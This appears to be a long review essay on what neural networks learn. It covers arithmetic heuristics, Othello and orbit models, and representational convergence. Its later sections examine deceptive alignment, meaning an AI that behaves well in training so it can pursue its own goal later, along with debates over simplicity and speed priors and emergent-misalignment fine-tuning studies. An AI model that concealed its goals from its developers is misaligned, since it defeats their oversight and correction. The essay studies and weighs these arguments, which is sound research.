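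The researchers looked for the parts of the network that produce the answer by replacing one part's output at a time with its output for a different sum. If the answer changed, that part mattered. A few components copied the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt, and neurons in the second half of the network then built up the answer there. This circuit accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on sums it could answer. In each of the later layers, 200 neurons, or about 1.5 per cent of the layer's total, were enough to compute the answer.

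Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68, one neuron responded because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of all answers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of answers ending in 8, and a third does the same for answers between 140 and 160. Only 158 fits all three patterns. Nikankin and colleagues could classify 91 per cent of the most important neurons as partial rules of this kind, which they call heuristics.

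The researchers then switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on sums to which the heuristic applied, and by less on other sums. The model still got many of the answers right because several heuristics support each answer.

Small networks trained on modular arithmetic first store answers and later replace them with a rule. Nikankin and colleagues found no such replacement in the published training checkpoints of the language model Pythia. Heuristics already explained most of the model's arithmetic at step 23,000 of 143,000, the earliest checkpoint with good accuracy, and the set of heuristics changed gradually after that.

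Rules of thumb like these differ from both a stored table and a standard algorithm. A model can use them to answer sums it never saw, because each pattern covers many pairs of numbers, but they are less reliable than an algorithm. When the smaller Llama3 model gave a wrong answer, it had plenty of relevant neurons, but their combined support for the right answer was too weak.

Two features of the study may have made the mechanism look more fragmented than it is. Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of heuristic after inspecting the neurons, so they could have mistaken parts of an unfamiliar procedure for separate rules. The models also processed each number as a single symbol, without the separate digits that people use to add in columns. Models that process one digit at a time might learn something closer to column addition.

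Later work has not settled the question. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a split between studies that find heuristics and studies that find structured pathways for individual digits. It lists Lindsey and colleagues' 2025 analysis of Anthropic's model Claude as evidence of structure. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, cite the same analysis as evidence of heuristics, because Claude added 36 and 59 partly by estimating that the total was around 92.

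Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a procedure. If one part of a network estimates a total at about 92 and another works out that the last digit must be 5, the nearest possible total is 95, which is correct. Two such partial rules form a complete method for addition if the estimate is always within four of the true total, but they are still special cases if they work only for familiar numbers.

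### What does a model of Othello games know about the board?

Board games make it easier to test what a model has learned, because researchers know the true state of the game at every point. Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of legal moves in Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 64 squares. Kumar and colleagues describe how the transformer's internal signals came to encode which pieces were where, although it had never seen a board. This is evidence that a network can learn about the process behind a sequence just by predicting the sequence. But other researchers later found that the network computed the positions of the pieces using many narrow rules. One rule applied only when a player had just moved to square A4 and the two squares next to it in that row were occupied.

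Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how such networks learn new tasks from a few examples. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on 100 examples, and repeated this with 100 different labellings. A network that uses the board should make the same prediction for two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and should often make different predictions for different positions. They scored both behaviours, with 1 as a perfect score and 0 meaning that the network's predictions are uninformative about the board.

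They also fine-tuned the networks on larger datasets with three ordinary questions about the board. The table compares a transformer first trained to predict moves with one that started from random weights.

| Test | Random starting weights | Trained on Othello moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the same position alike | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Treats different positions differently | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Which colour has more pieces? | 75% correct | 96% correct |
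| Does black have more pieces in the top or bottom half? | 86% correct | 97% correct |
| Does black have more pieces on the edges? | 97% correct | nearly 100% correct |

The transformer trained on moves chose a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time, yet this training did not improve its scores on the first two tests. It tended to confuse different positions that allow the same next moves. This makes sense for a compressor, because telling such positions apart does not help to predict the next move.

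The last three rows suggest that the transformer had still learned a good deal about the board. With random labels, it had to base its answers on the whole position, whereas the ordinary questions require only counts of pieces, which the rules for finding legal moves may already partly provide. Vafa and colleagues stress that networks with better scores on the first two tests also tended to answer the questions better, but the correlation ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 depending on the question and the measure of success.

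### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a network that predicts the movements of planets would learn Newton's law of gravity. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect score.

They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

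F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. To find out which law the transformer was using, they searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the force does not depend on the distance at all. When they applied the same search to a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

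In this test, a network given only positions can hardly infer the force, because the force depends on the planet's mass and a light planet follows almost the same path whatever its mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two correct force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so the network only had to infer the effect of distance. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do depend on both masses, but the resulting formula was still wrong.

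The transformer could make its predictions without Newton's law. Each simulated planet moved in an ellipse, as Kepler had described before Newton, and a network that identifies the ellipse from past positions can continue it without calculating forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) found that a transformer's context length, the number of past positions it can use, influences which method it learns. Transformers with a long context learned the geometry of the orbit, while those with a short context learned to calculate the next position from the local force.

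The short context alone was not enough. The original transformer treated each coordinate value as an unrelated symbol, so it had to learn from data that neighbouring values are close together in space. *From Kepler to Newton* corrects this and other weaknesses by building in general preferences such as spatial smoothness, but not the law of gravity. The original transformer therefore failed to find Newton's law because of its design and training, and its failure does not show that prediction can never lead to a physical law.

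Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three commercial language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave each model 450 positions and ten force values, and asked it to predict the remaining force values. They did not tell the models that the values were forces. Most predictions were poor. Five solar systems are too few for firm conclusions about these models, and newer models have since replaced all three, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

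### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network can produce the correct output for every possible input and still be disorganised inside. Kumar and colleagues compared two small networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of one pixel and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's outputs for all its inputs.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where users chose the pictures they liked best from a set of 15. An evolutionary algorithm then produced the next set by altering the networks that generated the chosen pictures. Kumar and colleagues trained the second network by gradient descent to reproduce the finished skull. It had the same design as the first but started from random weights.

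The Picbreeder network used largely the same calculations for the left and right halves of the skull. Changing one weight could open or close the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, the two halves came from different calculations, and changing any single weight distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation a fractured entangled representation, because separate parts of the network do the same job (fractured) and features that should be independent affect one another (entangled).

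This result might not carry over to language models. The network was trained to reproduce only one picture, so nothing in its training rewarded reusing calculations. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many skulls might learn that skulls are symmetrical, but they did not test this.

Gradient descent may not be the main cause. In an earlier experiment, researchers used the evolutionary algorithm behind Picbreeder to reproduce a fixed target picture, and the resulting networks were larger and more convoluted than the ones Picbreeder's users had evolved. Those users had no target, and they found symmetrical shapes long before any of the shapes looked like a skull.

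For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely on a few prompts. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. It got the first sum right and the second wrong in all three trials. Its successor, GPT-4, did not make this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list but failed in all three trials to do the same with the words of a sentence.

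These failures suggest that the models did not apply one general procedure to both versions of a task. But neither the failures nor GPT-4's correct answers show what happened inside the models. GPT-4 may have learned a single procedure for adding up objects, or separate procedures that cover more kinds of object. A test of outputs can distinguish the two possibilities only if it includes cases that the separate procedures do not cover.

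### Do different models learn the same thing?

If text and images come from the same world, models that compress them well might represent that world in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening. They found that as vision models and language models get larger, the two kinds of model increasingly represent the same things as similar.

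"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three reasons why different models' representations converge. A larger model can represent more functions, so the best solution is more likely to be among them. A model that must perform many tasks has fewer solutions available, because each task rules some out. A preference for simple functions narrows the choice further.

One way to measure agreement between a vision model and a language model is to compare nearest neighbours. Suppose we have 1,000 photographs with captions. For each photograph, we find the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly, and the ten captions that the language model represents most similarly to its caption. If the two lists have three items in common, the overlap is 30 per cent. Unrelated models would overlap by about 1 per cent by chance.

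Some similarity scores can rise with model size even if the models have no more in common. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 10 layers each give 100 comparisons, and two with 30 layers each give 900, so the larger models have more chances of a high score.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for this by randomly shuffling which items belong together to measure how high the scores would be by chance. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises the results, similarity between whole representations hardly increased with model size after this correction. Larger models still agreed more often on which items are close together, but not on how close they are.

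Shi, Han and colleagues challenged the correction in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026). They show that applying it to the best match over all layers can remove a trend in the similarity of whole representations, so they consider global convergence an open question.

Researchers also disagree about what any convergence between representations means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the apparent convergence may come from chance correlations, and that similarity alone does not establish what a representation is about.

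Even strong convergence between models would be only indirect evidence of general procedures. Two models can agree that a cat is more like a dog than like a car and still answer questions about cats by different methods. Models trained on much of the same web text could also converge because they learn the same rules of thumb.

### Is training a search for programs?

Some researchers describe deep learning as a kind of program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from examples. In this view, the network's design resembles a programmable chip, and training configures it to run a particular program. Some weights may be unused or redundant, so the program can be much shorter than the list of weights. These researchers propose that training tends to find such short programs.

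The rotation circuit that Nanda and colleagues found in a small transformer is a clear example of such a program. The proposal's prediction for a large language model is less clear. A collection of arithmetic heuristics and a lookup table are also programs, so the proposal rules nothing out unless it specifies how short the program should be and how to measure its length. Nobody has yet precisely defined a network's effective program, although some researchers hope that the learning coefficient from singular learning theory will help.

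One objection is that generalisation depends only on the function a network computes, not on the program it uses to compute it. If a table and a rotation circuit give the same answer to every input, they generalise equally well. To explain generalisation, it would then be enough to explain why networks learn simple functions.

Supporters reply that gradient descent acts on the weights, so the way a network computes a function influences what it can learn next. The two skull networks, for example, compute the same function and would have the same loss on any picture, but the same small change to a weight could turn one skull into another recognisable face and the other into a mess. Further training could therefore lead the two networks to different results.

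A preference for short programs also cannot explain everything about how networks learn. If it were all that mattered, network design and techniques such as random cropping should make little difference, but they often make a large one. Gradient descent is also very unlikely to find a pseudorandom generator, even though its program is short and a network can represent it, because partly correct versions predict the output no better than guessing. The transformers in Finzi and colleagues' experiments similarly failed on rule 30, despite its short description.

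The program-synthesis proposal is therefore more plausible for procedures that a network can learn in steps that each improve its predictions. Addition can be learned this way, since even a rule that gets only the last digit right helps. But learning in steps may also explain why language models stop at heuristics. Once a collection of partial rules gives mostly correct answers, a complete algorithm can reduce the loss only on the few sums that those rules get wrong.

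### Human limits and machine limits

People also have limited capacity, and they often learn general procedures from very few examples. In *Understanding Human Intelligence Through Human Limitations* (2020), the psychologist Thomas Griffiths traces characteristic features of human thought to limits on time, computation and communication. People have to learn from the experience of one lifetime, they have only one brain to compute with, and they cannot copy the contents of one brain into another.

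In Griffiths's account, limited time favours learners with strong expectations about the world, because they need fewer examples. Limited computation makes it worthwhile to break problems into parts and to choose carefully what to think about. Limited communication makes language, teaching and culture necessary for building up knowledge over generations.

Time limits language models' learning far less than it limits people's. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day over 80 years would read about 3.5 billion words. A training set of 15 trillion tokens contains several thousand times as much text. If that text includes enough examples of a task, a model can perform well using many separate rules, whereas a person with a few dozen examples would have to find a more general procedure.

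Limited computation affects language models and people differently. A language model has a fixed number of layers and weights, which limits what it can calculate for each token, but its developers can build a larger version or let it write out more intermediate steps. A person can use paper or a computer but cannot add neurons.

The limit on communication is weakest for copies of the same model. A developer can copy everything a model has learned by copying its weights, and can train many copies at once on different data and combine their updates after every step. Models with different designs cannot exchange weights this way, so they have to learn from each other's outputs, much as people do.

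The comparison suggests that the pressure towards general procedures should be strongest where training data are scarce. Kumar and colleagues expect fractured representations to be most harmful there, for example at the edge of human knowledge, because a model with separate rules for familiar cases has no rule for an unfamiliar one. Tests on common tasks such as adding small numbers are therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle problems its training text hardly covers.

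## Do these pressures affect what goals a trained system ends up with?

Some AI safety researchers worry about deceptive alignment, in which a system with a goal of its own behaves well in training because this will help it pursue that goal later. In training, such a system performs just like one with the intended goal, so the training data do not favour either one. Limits on description length and computation might then influence which one training produces.

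Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, describes a network that learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. In the training data, colour and shape predict the label equally well. When he swaps the colours, the network classifies by colour, so something besides the training data must have determined which feature it used. He argues that the same is true of which goal a system learns.

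### The simplicity argument

The argument concerns a capable system that already knows a great deal about the world, including what its developers want and how its training works. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, describes a simple version of Hubinger's analysis, which adds up three parts:

complexity of the system = world model + planning procedure + goal

If systems differ only in their goals, the one with the simplest goal has the shortest description. An intended goal such as being helpful, harmless and honest may take many bits to describe. But a system with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to behave well in training, so training could select the simplest of these goals. If the intended goal took 1,000 bits and the simplest alternative took 10, the deceptive system with the simpler goal would have a description 990 bits shorter.

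The argument is weaker when the intended goal is simple. Hubinger thinks that language models trained only to predict text are unlikely to become deceptive, mainly because prediction is a simple objective. Further training to win human approval could change that.

The argument also assumes that training ends at much the same simple solution whatever route it takes. Hubinger calls this low path dependence and cites grokking as evidence for it, but he also notes that copies of the language model BERT generalised very differently after fine-tuning on the same data. He leans slightly towards low path dependence.

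If the route does matter, so does the order in which a system learns things. Early in training, it may learn a rough substitute for the intended goal, such as moving right in a video game where the coin is always at the right edge. Hubinger expects gradient descent to improve such substitutes and the system's knowledge of the world at the same time, because improving either one brings diminishing returns. The system could then learn how its training works before its goal matches the intended one. From then on, it could perform well without any further change to its goal.

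The order of learning had a similar effect in Gibson and colleagues' small transformers, where slowing down one circuit changed which solution they learned. But those solutions were ways of predicting symbols, not goals.

### How much could a simpler goal save?

Carlsmith thinks the saving would be tiny. He measures simplicity by the number of parameters a network uses, because parameters are a resource that training has to allocate, whereas the length of a program depends on the programming language.

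He considers a model with a trillion parameters that uses 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters. A goal that needed only one parameter would save at most a millionth of the model's capacity.

Even this estimate is probably too high. A deceptive system would still need the concept of honesty to behave honestly in training, so it could use fewer parameters only for turning an existing concept into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may be harder to learn, but for someone who already understands both, it may be no harder to pursue.

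Suppose the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about a million billion, and each goal is specified by picking one of them. A 50-bit number is enough to identify any concept. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

If training favoured simple goals very strongly, and "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, training should produce systems with that goal even if hydrogen played no part in the training tasks. Carlsmith doubts this and finds it more plausible that goals would resemble something that mattered in training, but that resemblance might favour the intended goal too.

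### The cost of extra reasoning

The speed argument instead favours systems with the intended goal. A deceptive system has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal and keep checking that this is still true, whereas a system with the intended goal can start on the task at once.

Carlsmith imagines a network that can perform up to 10,000 successive steps for each input. Ten steps of extra reasoning would use 0.1 per cent of them. By his first estimate, the simpler goal saves at most 0.0001 per cent of the parameters, so he thinks the extra steps probably matter more than the saved parameters. But he adds that both effects "could easily be in the noise" compared with choices such as when to stop training. The reasoning would also add fewer steps if the system could do it in parallel with its task, or remember the conclusion.

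The two percentages are shares of different resources, so comparing them does not settle the question. Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, gives the opposite result. Increasing the running time from 9,990 steps to 10,000 adds only about 0.0014 bits, so shortening the goal's description by even one bit would outweigh it. Carlsmith's conclusion therefore depends on how strongly training penalises extra steps relative to extra parameters, which nobody has measured for goals.

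*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) tries to estimate this trade-off between description length and computation time by comparing the penalty for storing a fact with the penalty for working it out each time. The simplest deceptive system would store only its own goal, so for every task it would have to work out again what its developers wanted. The essay argues that storing this information usually carries the smaller penalty, because a search has to consider many wrong answers before it finds the right one. Similarly, stored rules about good moves can save a chess program a great deal of searching.

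The essay suggests starting with very little computation per action and allowing more only if the system performs badly. A deceptive system would need time both to find a good action and to do its extra reasoning, so a system with the intended goal should be able to succeed with less computation. This no longer works if the system can carry memories between tasks, because a deceptive system could then do the extra reasoning once and reuse the result.

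Hubinger objects that a strong preference for speed could harm generalisation. If model size is a proxy for running time, the fastest model that fits the data is the smallest one that fits it, and in double descent the test error peaks at about that size. The essay replies that a moderate limit need not do much harm.

A preference for speed could also bring back a preference for simplicity. When tasks vary widely, the fastest solution may be a general learner that searches for a procedure while it runs. If that search favours short procedures, the simplicity argument applies again inside the learner. According to the essay, this is unlikely, because the original training process could probably have found any much better procedure with a little more effort.

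Even a successful limit on deceptive reasoning would not guarantee that the system learns the intended goal. According to the essay, the system could still learn the simplest goal that fits the training tasks, and this goal might lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

### Do arguments about programs apply to neural networks?

Belrose and Pope (2024) reject the simplicity argument and the related counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. According to the counting argument, training will probably produce a deceptive goal because many more goals are compatible with deception than with honest good behaviour.

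They compare this with a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers to each. Almost every function that fits the 992 examples gives wrong answers to the rest, so if we only counted functions, we would expect the network to fail on new sums. In the experiment they cite, the network generalised. They conclude that training isn't likely to find a bad solution just because many exist.

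The usual reply to the counting argument is that one should count settings of the weights rather than functions. Simple functions correspond to many more settings than complex ones, so counting this way predicts that networks will generalise. Defenders of the argument say that the wrong goals still outweigh the right one under any reasonable weighting of this kind, but that further claim needs evidence about how networks represent goals.

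Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. By the same reasoning, trained networks should overfit, because giving the same answer to every new case is simpler than answering each one correctly, yet they usually generalise. But this comparison leaves out the bits needed to store the training examples. For the modulo-97 table, storing the examples takes far more bits than storing the rule.

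There is a stronger objection to using program length at all. Developers fix a network's size, structure and running time before training begins. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights and never compares programs of different lengths. On this view, Solomonoff's method and the speed prior (which favours faster programs) have little to do with neural networks.

Others reply that a preference for short programs can appear even when the size is fixed. Suppose a program must fit in a memory of exactly 300 bits. A 200-bit program leaves 100 bits free, so 2¹⁰⁰ settings of the memory contain it, while only 2⁵⁰ contain a 250-bit program. A random setting is therefore 2⁵⁰ times as likely to contain the shorter program. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured a similar bias in networks of fixed size.

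This reply does not fix the speed argument, because an ordinary network runs all its layers for every input. Ten extra steps of reasoning therefore do not make it slower. The extra steps matter only if they displace useful work or need more layers than the network has.

It is also unclear which kind of simplicity real networks favour. ReLU networks are biased towards functions that change gradually, and in singular learning theory a longer program that tolerates errors can be favoured over a shorter one. The length of a goal written in Python may therefore be a poor predictor of how easily a network would learn it.

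Belrose and Pope think the known biases of networks make deception less likely. A bias toward gradual change should make it hard to learn a sudden switch from good to bad behaviour, and networks that act like collections of shallow ones should struggle with long chains of reasoning. Networks can overcome the first bias when the data require it, as when they learn modular addition, but a deceptive system would gain nothing during training from learning such a switch.

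They also question whether a trained system has a separate part that stores its goal. In their view, training produces many context-dependent habits, and a goal is our summary of the resulting behaviour. If so, the sum of world model, planning procedure and goal does not describe a real system, and training may be unable to replace a long goal with a short one.

The video game with the coin is one of the few cases in which researchers have watched a goal-like habit change. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which a network learned to move right instead of collecting the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of per cent of training games corrected this, and the network did not learn a strange rule that covered only the altered games. Defenders of the simplicity argument reply that such a network could not have reasoned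 about its own training, whereas a deceptive system would collect the coin in the altered games too.

The dispute continues. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, restates the counting argument so that it applies only if there is no good reason to expect training to favour the goals people want.

### Bad advice that spreads

Fine-tuning experiments give more direct evidence of how far training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour. Betley and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with new datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. They also note that experts surveyed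 before the original finding was published had not expected it.

A model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice could learn a narrow rule, to give bad advice about medicine, or a general rule, to give bad advice about everything. Both fit the fine-tuning data, which contain only medical questions. The narrow rule seems closer to the data, but the general one needs no condition about the topic.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) found that the general solution is more stable than the narrow one and more efficient, meaning that it reaches a low loss with a smaller change to the weights. A likely reason is that the narrow solution has to change the model's answers to medical questions while leaving its other answers alone. The efficiency finding resembles Varma and colleagues' account of grokking, in which weight decay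 favours the more efficient circuit.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. In most of their experiments, with this and other models, broad misbehaviour increased as the training loss fell. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on other topics. The differences they found were small and shrank as they tested more questions. This suggests that the narrow solution is hard to reach by ordinary training, although they changed only the learning-rate schedule.

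The same researchers also fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers caused more misbehaviour than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted answers caused some. Part of the effect may therefore come from fine-tuning weakening the model's earlier safety training, rather than from the model learning a general rule to behave badly.

### How general is the general solution?

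In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the misbehaviour does not spread evenly. They tested 12 combinations of six models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, and four fine-tuning datasets. For each of 822 test questions, they measured how differently the original model represented that question and the average fine-tuning question. They then fine-tuned the model and had another language model rate how harmful its answers were.

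Answers tended to be less harmful the further the question was from the fine-tuning data. The average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell with distance. This probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because the researchers averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the network layer that gave the best result.

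The form of the examples mattered as well as their content. Li and colleagues took the bad medical advice and a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and rewrote both as requests for short programs that returned the same sentences. They also rewrote the insecure code as advice. The code versions caused less misbehaviour than advice versions with the same content, with an average difference of 52.5 per cent.

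If training on every dataset produced the same general rule, the resulting changes inside the model should be similar. Li and colleagues compared the direction in which fine-tuning shifted a model's internal signals. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In the model trained on medical advice, removing its own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the direction learned from insecure code raised them to 15.3 per cent.

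In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested how durable the change is. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The misbehaviour appeared, vanished after about 40 safe examples and did not return during the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, which made the safe behaviour look much more robust than it was. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and further risky examples could make the model misbehave again.

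These results fit a preference for small changes to the weights that have broad effects, but "broad" has to mean broad across inputs the model already treats as similar. We can't tell from a short English description, such as "give bad advice", which inputs those are.

### Is a broad habit a goal?

One popular explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model adopts an evil character. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models, which were either told to act evil or shown eight examples of evil answers. If fine-tuning only switched on the same character, harmfulness should vary with distance from the fine-tuning data in a similar way for the fine-tuned and prompted models.

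| Method | Average correlation between distance and harmfulness | Range across four models |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.75 | −0.86 to −0.64 |
| Instruction to act evil | −0.08 | −0.66 to 0.69 |
| Eight examples of evil answers | 0.43 | −0.01 to 0.77 |

Only fine-tuning gave a consistent pattern. This is evidence against a complete change of character, and so against the model having acquired one harmful goal that it pursues everywhere. The model could still have a harmful disposition that some questions bring out more strongly than others.

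The experiments show that a preference for efficient solutions can affect how widely a trained disposition applies, but they do not test the simplicity and speed arguments about deceptive goals. The fine-tuning data reward bad advice, so the models behave badly in training too and do not need to reason about why they should appear well behaved. The researchers also did not measure how many bits it takes to describe a goal or how many steps a deceptive system would need. To test the arguments about deception, researchers would need systems that behave equally well in training for different reasons, and a way to identify those reasons by examining the systems' internals.
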